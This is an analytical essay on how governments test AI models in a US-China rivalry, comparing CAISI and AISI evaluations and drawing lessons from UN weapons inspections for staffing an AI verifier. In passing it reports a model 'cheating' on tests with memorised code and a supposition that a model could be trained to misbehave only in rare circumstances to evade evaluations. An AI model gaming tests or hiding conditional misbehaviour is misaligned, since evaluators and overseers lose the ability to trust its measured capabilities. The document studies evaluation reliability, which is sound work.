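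p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time. CAISI then looked for the date when American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

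The size of the gap depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, so the abstract puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. Giving most of the weight to mathematics would have made the gap much smaller, and giving more weight to hacking would have made it larger.

DeepSeek's lower scores on private tests may mean that it had seen the public questions in training. Memory can inflate a score. When the security company Irregular tested a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined in one exercise, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen American-style closed models do this too. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public,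 so memory cannot fully explain its lower scores. It was probably also weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions.

CAISI took some sensible precautions. It chose its tests before seeing the results, gave the models equal budgets, and ran them with a standard agent from AISI's Inspect software. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that it had not set the model up badly. Chinese readers have to trust that CAISI chose the tests in advance, but it could easily fix this by publishing the list before each evaluation.

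A model's scores depend on the evaluator's settings as well as its choice of tasks. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer, it used a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, recommends for mathematics. Without the prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower, so an evaluator that wanted to make a Chinese model look weak could have left it out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets.

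### Agreement and disagreement with other testers

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The GLM-5.2 tests left out the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek had done poorly, so the change in the overall gap from eight months to six does not necessarily mean that China was catching up.

AISI used different tasks and reached a similar figure for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it first gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6. It then tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network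 result because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the Chinese models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The agreement between AISI and CAISI is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals would be. The two institutes work together and both use the Inspect software, so a weakness in it could affect both results.

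Private companies gave GLM-5.2 better marks. Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's cyber tests were harder. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and has to build a working attack from it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. These results don't conflict, because a model can be as good as its rivals at finding flaws and much worse at building attacks from them. An agreement would have to specify which of the two abilities it limits.

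Even on a single benchmark, the scoring rule can nearly erase a large gap between models. CAISI counts partial progress on ExploitBench, and by that measure Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. When Anthropic ran the benchmark itself, it counted only complete attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts (14%) and GLM-5.3 in 50 (12%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the benchmark's 41 flaws, too few flaws to conclude much from a two-point difference. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous.

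Measuring a lag in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 was then only a few months behind by the calendar but scored far below both on ExploitBench.

The same result can sound calming or alarming depending on how it is described. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August, was about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic found it close to Mythos Preview, a model from April, four months before GLM-5.3, so the two findings agree almost exactly. In November the House Homeland Security Committee used them to argue that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. That may well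 be true, but the two findings are different descriptions of one result.

In July, AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it "significantly below" the best American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on ExploitBench, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. But it completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, something only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few tests. They based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which they said made the rating less certain.

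The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, although CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. The difference is unimportant for understanding the model, but if an agreement set a limit at 23%, GLM-5.2 would exceed it according to the joint assessment and not according to CAISI's earlier report.

### Which American model is the yardstick

CAISI's findings on cost changed from one report to the next, partly because of the model it chose for comparison. In 2025 it found that GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap American model, cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar work. It had chosen GPT-5-mini on the grounds that the two models performed similarly. In 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the newer GPT-5.4 mini and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven tests. AISI chose larger American models and found much bigger differences.

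| Tester | Chinese model | American model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | American model 35% cheaper on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Chinese model between 53% cheaper and 41% dearer |
| AISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | $0.28 per task against $12.50 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $6.12 per task against $15.17 |

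In AISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper. AISI used only hacking tasks and advertised prices, so its figures don't contradict CAISI's. AISI matched models by their skill at hacking. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as DeepSeek on public tests and didn't cost much more per token (developers charge by the token, a fragment of text). Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI's rule is reasonable for a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate product, but it excluded expensive American models, even if many customers were choosing between those models and DeepSeek.

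Comparisons of safeguards have a similar problem. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it ran the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters their developers add. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a person who had downloaded it would. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. This is the right comparison for someone worried about misuse, because downloaded weights come without those filters. But it measures the difference between open and closed release as well as the difference between a Chinese developer and an American one. A comparison with an American open-weight model would separate the two.

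When CAISI measured capability, it did the reverse and switched off the American models' filters so that refusals would not lower their scores. This was also reasonable, but it made the American models look more dangerous, or more capable, than they are for an ordinary customer.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can check GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, which is public, but not the American models' scores, because CAISI tested those models with their filters off. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the size of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models.

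Other results depend on private tests. CAISI keeps its current hijacking test, its questions on misuse and PortBench private. A rival could write similar questions and check for the same pattern, but any difference in results might come from the questions. The abstract puzzles are also secret, but neither government controls access to them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation, holds them and has let a few outsiders use them.

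American accusations of copying are much harder to check. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, accused six Chinese companies of training their models on answers from American ones, a technique called distillation. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, using intermediaries to hide where the requests came from, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

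The advisory accuses Z.ai of using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to train its models' reasoning, and disputes DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because that figure omits the cost of the copied data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Graphistry had suggested in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be a copy of the same two American models, which gives the charge against Z.ai a little outside support. But a laboratory cannot settle the charge by testing the model, because similar answers can have innocent causes. The American companies' account records would be the best evidence, but even those would not show what officials in Beijing knew.

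The accusation may be entirely correct, but its timing and purpose would still make a Chinese reader cautious, because CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, presented the problem partly as a threat to the American lead. The NSA, which signed the advisory, also decides which models count as dangerous under Trump's June order.

The House committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report in November 2026, after an investigation that began in April. The report combines evidence from classified briefings, the September advisory, NIST's assessment of Z.ai's model, and documents obtained from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. One annex concerns Z.ai and the Chinese military's cyber force, and another is classified.

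Congress does not test models, but in its report it used NIST's measurement of GLM-5.3 to help argue for building American alternatives and imposing costs on Chinese companies. A Chinese developer considering letting American testers see an unreleased model would expect its results to appear in a similar report.

The committees also found that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is possible, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances, but a developer can't rebut the accusation by passing a test. The classified annex may contain better evidence, but China and most Americans cannot read it.

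| What an outsider would need | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published weights and a public test | GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench; DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on GPQA-Diamond |
| Special access to a closed model | The American scores in the same comparisons, with filters switched off |
| The evaluator's private questions | PortBench; the tests of hijacking and misuse in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report |
| Company records or intelligence | Copying by the six companies; Beijing's knowledge of it; the House report's classified annex |

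### Chinese tests of American models

Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports should be treated the same way, even though the laboratory does not speak for the Chinese government. Its February 2026 cyber ranking put the same country ahead as CAISI did, although the two used different tasks and models. An outsider can rerun the tests on the Chinese open-weight models if the laboratory supplies its simulated targets. Rerunning them on the American models may not be possible, because the developers may have changed or withdrawn the versions that the laboratory used.

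The September advisory could make such tests less reliable. To fight copying, the agencies suggested that American companies quietly send suspected operators to weaker models or alter the answers they get. One warning sign is heavy use around the clock without normal human pauses, and a laboratory running thousands of automated tests would show much the same pattern. If Shanghai AI Laboratory tested an American model through an ordinary account today and got a low score, it could not rule out that the developer had deliberately given it a weaker model. The February tests came before this advice, but any future Chinese assessment of a closed American model will need the developer's promise that the model being tested is the real one.

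### Findings that did not suit Washington

CAISI has published several results that look unwelcome to an administration that wants American AI to dominate. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was mostly cheaper than its nearest American equivalent, seven months after Lutnick celebrated the opposite result. It said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had the best score on one mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5, and was relatively uncensored in English, though heavily censored in Chinese.

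However, almost any finding about a Chinese model's capability will please some part of the US government. Officials who want Americans to avoid Chinese products can use a report that the models are weak, while those who want more money for American AI or tighter export controls can use a report that they are strong. The House committees made the second kind of argument when they found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price and quality customers wanted.

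The hijacking results for GLM-5.2 are better evidence of honesty because they are harder to use in this way. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on the model, and none succeeded. When CAISI developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. Less than a year earlier, susceptibility to hijacking had been one of the main American complaints about DeepSeek. An evaluator determined to condemn Chinese models would probably have left these results out. Favorable results from a hostile evaluator deserve more weight than another accusation would. However, the hijacking test is private, so Z.ai cannot show its customers the test it passed.

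CAISI's reports have also become less political in one respect. Those on DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking measured agreement with Communist Party positions, but the 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, complained to Lutnick about the omission and asked whether CAISI would test for propaganda again (Khanna (2026)). China should welcome the change, but Khanna's letter shows that the opposition, as well as the administration, wants the political tests restored. CAISI may also still be running them without publishing the results.

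AISI's findings are less useful for judging independence. Its study of open-weight models contained little that could embarrass the British government, because Britain has no leading model in the comparison. The study did list benefits of open weights, including for AISI's own research, alongside the dangers.

### Why a handful of reports settles little

All five CAISI reports found that the Chinese model was behind the best American ones. Irregular and Shanghai AI Laboratory also found American models ahead. If that was true, an honest evaluator and a biased one would both have reported it, so the result is almost no evidence of whether CAISI is biased. A report on a Chinese model that other testers considered the best in the world would be better evidence, but CAISI has not yet had to write one.

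The unwelcome findings cannot prove that CAISI is unbiased either. Suppose an evaluator distorted one report in ten. Five reports chosen at random would all be honest with probability

0.9^5 = 59%

A reader would need 29 reports to have a 95% chance of seeing even one distorted report, and would still have to recognise it.

CAISI's published reports are also not a random sample of its 40 or more evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the June halt on publishing as a pause while the government carried out Trump's order. Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, followed by NIST's estimate for GLM-5.3, and all three models are Chinese. If officials are holding back reports on American models, the published record would be misleading even if every number in it were correct.

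Nationality is also hard to separate from other differences between the models. The Chinese models in these reports were open-weight or soon to be, while the strongest American ones were closed. Testers could run most of the Chinese models on their own machines but usually had to reach the American ones through cloud services. They had help from American developers but mostly tested Chinese models without developer help. If CAISI's measurements were a few points too low for Chinese models, any of these differences or a deliberate choice could be the cause.

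## Inspectors lent by governments and inspectors employed by international bodies

CAISI's published reports are too few to show whether a government's own testers can judge a rival fairly, but weapons inspectors have a much longer record. Some stayed on their governments' payrolls while they worked for an international body, an arrangement called secondment. Others were employed by the body itself as international civil servants and had to refuse instructions from any government. The United Nations tried both arrangements in Iraq, one after the other.

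### The UN Special Commission

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq complied, and left nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, had no approved budget. Governments therefore lent him almost all his staff and paid their wages, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

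Ekeus or his deputy would write to a country's mission in New York to ask for a particular person or skill. The people who came signed contracts promising to take no instructions from outside governments and to share nothing without permission. Charles Duelfer, whom the US State Department lent as deputy chairman in 1993, acknowledged in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that many of them came from national security establishments. He saw no alternative, since few other employers need experts on ballistic missiles.

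Governments also lent UNSCOM equipment and information. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane and its crew, and paid the cost of about $7 million a year. In Bahrain, where inspectors gathered before flying to Baghdad, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway that offered maps, cameras and secure meeting rooms. American officials sometimes showed the inspectors satellite photographs but did not let them keep any. Iraq's security agencies were hiding weapons material, and from 1994 Israeli experts helped UNSCOM work out how those agencies were organised. Russia handed over records of the Scud missiles Iraq had received, and briefed the Iraqis on the same information.

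With this help, UNSCOM largely disarmed Iraq. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, a review for the Security Council, credited it with accounting for 817 of 819 imported missiles and getting rid of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden until 1995. Foreign intelligence deserves only part of the credit for that discovery. UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994, and the decisive clue was that Iraq had bought tons of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria and hospitals buy by the kilogram. Duelfer thought that by 1995 UNSCOM knew more about Iraq's weapons than any government did, which also made its files worth stealing.

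### American spying through UNSCOM

When an interviewer asked Duelfer how much of UNSCOM's information went back to governments through their nationals, he answered, "Frankly, a lot." Some of this was unavoidable, because a Russian engineer asked to assess an Iraqi engine has to see it. But some was avoidable, and Ekeus said that in 1991 he had to stop American team leaders from reporting their findings directly to Washington.

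Iraq had complained of spying for years when American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had listened to Iraqi communications through UNSCOM. Officials admitted part of this. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that they said the United States had received intelligence from the inspections, but only as a by-product of the search for weapons. In the operation they confirmed, scanners picked up radio messages from Iraqi units that were moving material out of the inspectors' way. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation and wanted the information. But the people hiding the weapons also belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so the United States learned about him as well.

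Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that March on a second operation, which did not help UNSCOM. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons sites, and from March 1996 a chain of radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The intercepts were useful to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. Officials told Gellman that they had considered how exposure would damage arms control, but had decided that discovery was unlikely. According to his sources, the CIA told Duelfer about the operation to help keep UNSCOM's headquarters from interfering, but the US government did not tell Ekeus or his successor as chairman, Richard Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

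Gellman based his story on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus did not believe it, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed an extra antenna. However, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their earlier flat denials, and they would probably have repeated them if the story had been false.

Other accusations are supported by much less evidence. Scott Ritter, an American and one of UNSCOM's former chief inspectors, claimed that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News noted that he did not offer proof of everything he said. Vest and Madsen (1999) alleged that France and Russia had also used inspectors as spies.

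| Claim | How well established |
|---|---|
| The United States gained intelligence through UNSCOM | Officials admitted it |
| UNSCOM's leaders knew of one eavesdropping operation | The US government confirmed it |
| Americans hid antennas in UNSCOM's relays without its chairmen's knowledge | Probable, though Ekeus doubted it |
| CIA officers used an inspection to help a coup attempt | Unproven |
| French and Russian inspectors spied for their governments | Unproven |

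The inspections had already stopped before the spying reports appeared. Iraq barred American inspectors in late 1997, and in August 1998 it refused to let UNSCOM visit any new sites. The inspectors left on 16 December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never went back. The reports made it very hard to restart inspections under the same name. During the debate on a replacement, one member of the Security Council complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authority, according to United Nations (1999). The Council voted for a new commission in December 1999, with France, Russia and China abstaining.

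### What UNMOVIC changed

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. His organisational plan, United Nations (2000), made nearly all the staff UN employees on UN pay. He could accept government-paid experts only in special circumstances. UNMOVIC also trained a reserve of specialists from more than 50 countries and gave them short UN contracts when it needed them. Iraqi oil sales paid for everything, so Blix did not have to ask governments for money.

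The plan also limited the use of intelligence. Governments could pass information only to Blix or to one office, whose head would assess it and share it with the few people who needed it. The flow was to be "one-way only". But Blix's staff could still ask a government to clarify a tip or tell it what sort of information would help, and a question such as whether anyone had seen lorries at a particular factory could show an intelligence agency where inspectors were looking.

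UNMOVIC bought its own satellite photographs but still borrowed American and French aircraft. It also inherited encryption that a member state had supplied for the inspectors' messages. The UN accepted that countries with advanced codebreaking might be able to read those messages, because the encryption was meant to keep the inspectors' plans from Iraq. That weakness would be unacceptable for an AI verifier in an agreement between the United States and China, because the countries under inspection would be the ones with the best codebreakers.

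UNMOVIC's independence left it with less experience. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those on government contracts had to apply for the new posts. *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, a set of slides from the U.S. Department of Defense, criticized the new commission for lacking the expertise to judge whether Iraq was complying. The slides also warned that Washington might hold back sensitive intelligence because so few Americans worked there. The Pentagon had an obvious interest in keeping its influence, but UNMOVIC's own review partly supports the criticism about expertise. Very few states had people who had made chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and the commission struggled to find them.

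### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC had a neutral staff, but Iraq still refused to let it in for almost three years. One reason was that the Security Council's resolution did not promise a definite end to sanctions, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Iraq gave way in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

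From 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. It found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew farther than the Council allowed, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of the missiles. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Blix did not claim there were none, and said he needed months more to find out. He later said that tips from Western intelligence had led to finds at only three sites, none of which contained weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA showed that documents from the US government about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

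The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. An American-led search of the occupied country, which Duelfer directed from 2004, found no stockpiles either. The inspectors had therefore been right not to confirm the claims of two of the Council's most powerful members. Lent inspectors might have reported the same thing, so this does not prove that UN contracts were the reason they didn't confirm those claims. But if the American and British governments had been paying most of UNMOVIC's staff, they would have had an easy way to pressure the inspectors in early 2003.

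UNMOVIC's findings were accurate, but the US-led invasion of Iraq went ahead anyway. An AI verifier would face the same difficulty, because nothing would compel Washington or Beijing to act on a finding it disliked.

### The legal duty of loyalty

UNMOVIC's staff came under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to seek or accept instructions from any government and bars governments from trying to influence them. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute contains nearly the same words and also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause for staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention.

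UNSCOM's lent experts had made much the same promise, but UNMOVIC changed who paid the inspectors and who could end their careers. For many inspectors that change was only temporary, because someone on a three-year contract who hopes to return to a defence ministry still has to consider what the ministry wants.

Both the United States and China have tested these rules. In 1953 the US government began investigating the loyalty of Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to. In 2018 Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who had run the UN's economic and social department, told Chinese state television that he had ordered a Uyghur activist out of a UN meeting, and that a Chinese official had to defend his country's interests. An American considering a Chinese inspector would also doubt that Article 100 of the UN Charter could override China's National Intelligence Law.

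International bodies can do little to punish a disloyal employee. Duelfer argued that staff lent by governments were easier to control, since the chairman could telephone the government concerned and have a suspect on a plane home within two days. A UN employee could appeal, and the evidence against him might come from a defector who could not testify. UNSCOM faced such a case in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected and said that Iraq had been paying one of the commission's translators. Duelfer later became convinced that Iraq had also bribed a second person, who was on the UN payroll.

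Duelfer had been part of the lending system and so had reason to defend it, but his point about discipline is a good one. Discipline works only if the lending government did not ask for the spying, so a chairman could not have solved the problem of the antennas by calling Washington.

Lent experts also cause suspicion because their own governments pay them. Poorer countries complained that richer ones were buying influence by lending staff to the UN, so in 1997 the General Assembly told the UN's administration to phase out most of these staff. The IAEA still uses "cost-free experts", whom member governments pay.

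### Refusing named inspectors

A state that suspects an inspector can often keep the inspector out without proving anything. The IAEA needs a country's consent for each inspector it assigns there, and the country may later withdraw it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject listed inspectors in advance, but it must accept the team once notified of an inspection.

A state's right to reject individual inspectors makes inspections easier to accept, but the state can also use it to remove the inspectors most likely to catch violations. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. It condemned the decision, but Iran had a legal right to make it. Iraq had no such right when it barred all Americans from UNSCOM in 1997. UNSCOM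 withdrew its whole staff rather than let Iraq choose inspectors by nationality.

The rule about notice is worth copying for AI. If a government could reject testers after learning which model they would examine and who else was on the team, it could turn away the only specialist in biological weapons.

### Iran and the IAEA

The IAEA's inspectors are international civil servants, but governments supply much of the information they use to decide where to look. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive on Iran's past nuclear work, and Israel passed material from it to the agency. Inspectors then visited several places that Iran had not declared and took their own samples. They found uranium particles at some of these places, including a site called Turquzabad, and were not satisfied with Iran's explanations.

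Iranian officials object to the IAEA using information from third parties at all. According to Pan-African News Wire (2025), Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that a third party might be a spy whose information was wrong. An Iranian member of parliament asked why the agency listened to Israel, which has not even joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's best answer is the particles, because its own inspectors collected them. But a hostile state can influence an honest inspectorate by choosing which suspicions to pass on. Inspectors who receive twenty tips about one country and none about another will find more violations in the first, even if both are cheating.

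On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran's foreign ministry said that a "biased report" by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had helped to justify the attack, according to RT's *Iran blames IAEA chief’s ‘betrayal’ for strikes on nuclear sites*. Grossi replied that he had reported the facts and that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, so the two governments had attacked without waiting for such proof.

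Iran also accuses the IAEA of betraying its secrets. Iranian media published documents that supposedly showed Grossi working with Israel. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in them, and Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described one as an apparent plan for a university panel discussion. Both outlets are Israeli and so not independent, but the published documents do seem to be weak evidence. The member of parliament who complained about Israel also claimed that guards had found microchips in inspectors' shoes, according to Iran Front Page's *Iranian MP*. No independent body has confirmed any of these claims.

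Grossi accused Iran of obtaining and analysing confidential IAEA documents. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported his statement that the agency had conclusive evidence, but that claim too comes from one side of the dispute.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening new attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential. The complaint is reasonable whatever one thinks of Iran's programme, because the reward is far more than an inspector earns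 in a career and could tempt one to break the duty of secrecy in the IAEA's Statute.

Even if nobody sells or leaks anything, the agency reports to its member states, including the United States. An inspected country may fear that an accurate report will help an enemy choose targets. Keeping secret which staff saw what cannot remove that fear, because the agency's job is to inform its members.

### The dispute over Douma

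The OPCW's worst dispute began among its own inspectors, over the deaths of dozens of people on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Syria and Russia said the rebels and their helpers had staged the scene.

In March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but it had no mandate to say who. Internal documents then began to leak. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, had concluded that two gas cylinders found at the scene were more likely to have been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another inspector, Brendan Whelan, had complained that managers had cut important doubts from a draft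 of the interim report. American officials were also alleged to have met the team and argued that Syria was guilty. That would have been an attempt at the kind of influence the Convention forbids, but no independent investigator appears to have tested the allegation.

The OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 the investigators found that Whelan and Henderson had breached confidentiality. Arias said the two men had drawn their conclusions from incomplete information, since Whelan had left the organisation before most of the analysis and Henderson had played only a small supporting role. The inquiry was about the leaks, so it could not settle the scientific argument.

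Later findings went against the dissenters. In January 2023, a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team had considered whether the attack was staged and concluded that it was not. Russia rejected the findings, partly because it denied that the OPCW had the right to assign blame. The UN's commission of inquiry on Syria had also concluded in 2018 that a helicopter had delivered the chlorine. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that the government's officials had forced them to deny the attack.

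The evidence for a Syrian attack is now strong, but the OPCW handled the disagreement badly. It never brought the dissenters and their colleagues together to argue the technical points in front of outside experts. Russia could therefore present two experienced inspectors, Henderson and Whelan, as silenced by the organisation. Henderson is South African and Whelan is Irish, so a rule about nationality would not have prevented the quarrel. A rule allowing inspectors to attach a dissenting technical opinion to a report might have prevented it. AI testers would need such a rule at least as much, because they will often disagree about whether a model completed a dangerous task by itself or with an accidental hint.

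Rules about staff also did not protect the OPCW from spying by outsiders. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

### Limits on length of service

The OPCW (2003) policy on tenure normally limits staff to seven years of service, which keeps any person or country from treating a post as its own. UNSCOM had this problem, because its deputy chairman was always an American. When other governments objected in 1997, Russia proposed five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Security Council. The Council did not agree to the proposal, which might have made the problem worse.

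The OPCW's members have since loosened the limit because it caused the organisation to lose expertise. The OPCW (2022) decided to rehire some former inspectors, and participants in the following year's discussions acknowledged that the policy might make the organisation less effective. According to the OPCW vacancy notice *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, returning inspectors may stay for three years and must coach their colleagues. The OPCW (2025) then allowed wider rehiring in exceptional cases.

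Moving people between jobs inside an organisation is difficult for a similar reason. UNMOVIC planned to rotate its staff between inspecting sites in Iraq and analysing the results in New York, so that each group would understand the other's work. But it had too few experienced people, and the two departments fought over them.

Time limits protect the organisation against staff who have grown too comfortable, but they can also weaken an inspector's independence. An inspector who must leave in two years has to look for another job, and her most likely employers are her own government and the industry she has been inspecting. She therefore has more reason than a permanent official to avoid offending them.

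### Staffing an AI verifier

Far fewer people can test a frontier model well than can recognise a chemical shell, and most of those testers work for the countries or companies that an agreement would cover. In a hypothetical pool of 60 people able to lead a test for dangerous abilities, 35 might be American or British, 15 Chinese and 10 from elsewhere. If China refused the Americans and Britons, and the United States refused the Chinese, the remaining 10 would have to lead every test in both countries. An unlimited right to refuse testers would therefore come close to letting a country block testing altogether. The parties could instead give each side a fixed number of refusals.

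Time limits on employment would also be hard to get right. A body with 100 testers, about as many technical staff as AISI has, would have to replace at least 14 of them a year under a seven-year limit and 33 under a three-year limit. Shorter terms would keep its knowledge up to date, because someone who left an AI company six years ago may understand little about how the newest models work. But they would also require many more recruits and send more people home with recent secrets.

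Secrets about AI become outdated quickly. The Chinese models that CAISI and AISI tested in 2026 were mostly four to eight months behind the best American ones. If a tester who left the verifier had to wait a year before joining a government laboratory or a developer, much of what she knew about a model's abilities would be out of date, although a method for defeating its safeguards might still work. The verifier would have to pay her for that year.

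UNMOVIC's combination of a permanent staff and a trained reserve seems the best model for an AI verifier, with one change. The verifier could borrow specialists to write and mark difficult tests, but its own employees, preferably from countries outside the dispute, should run the computers and hold the records. The Americans in Gellman's account got their access by installing and maintaining UNSCOM's equipment. Some of the commission's technical staff detected mysterious bursts of radio transmission but could not identify the source. A lent engineer who looked after an AI verifier's test servers could copy a model's weights, which would be a much greater loss than a few months of intercepted radio traffic.

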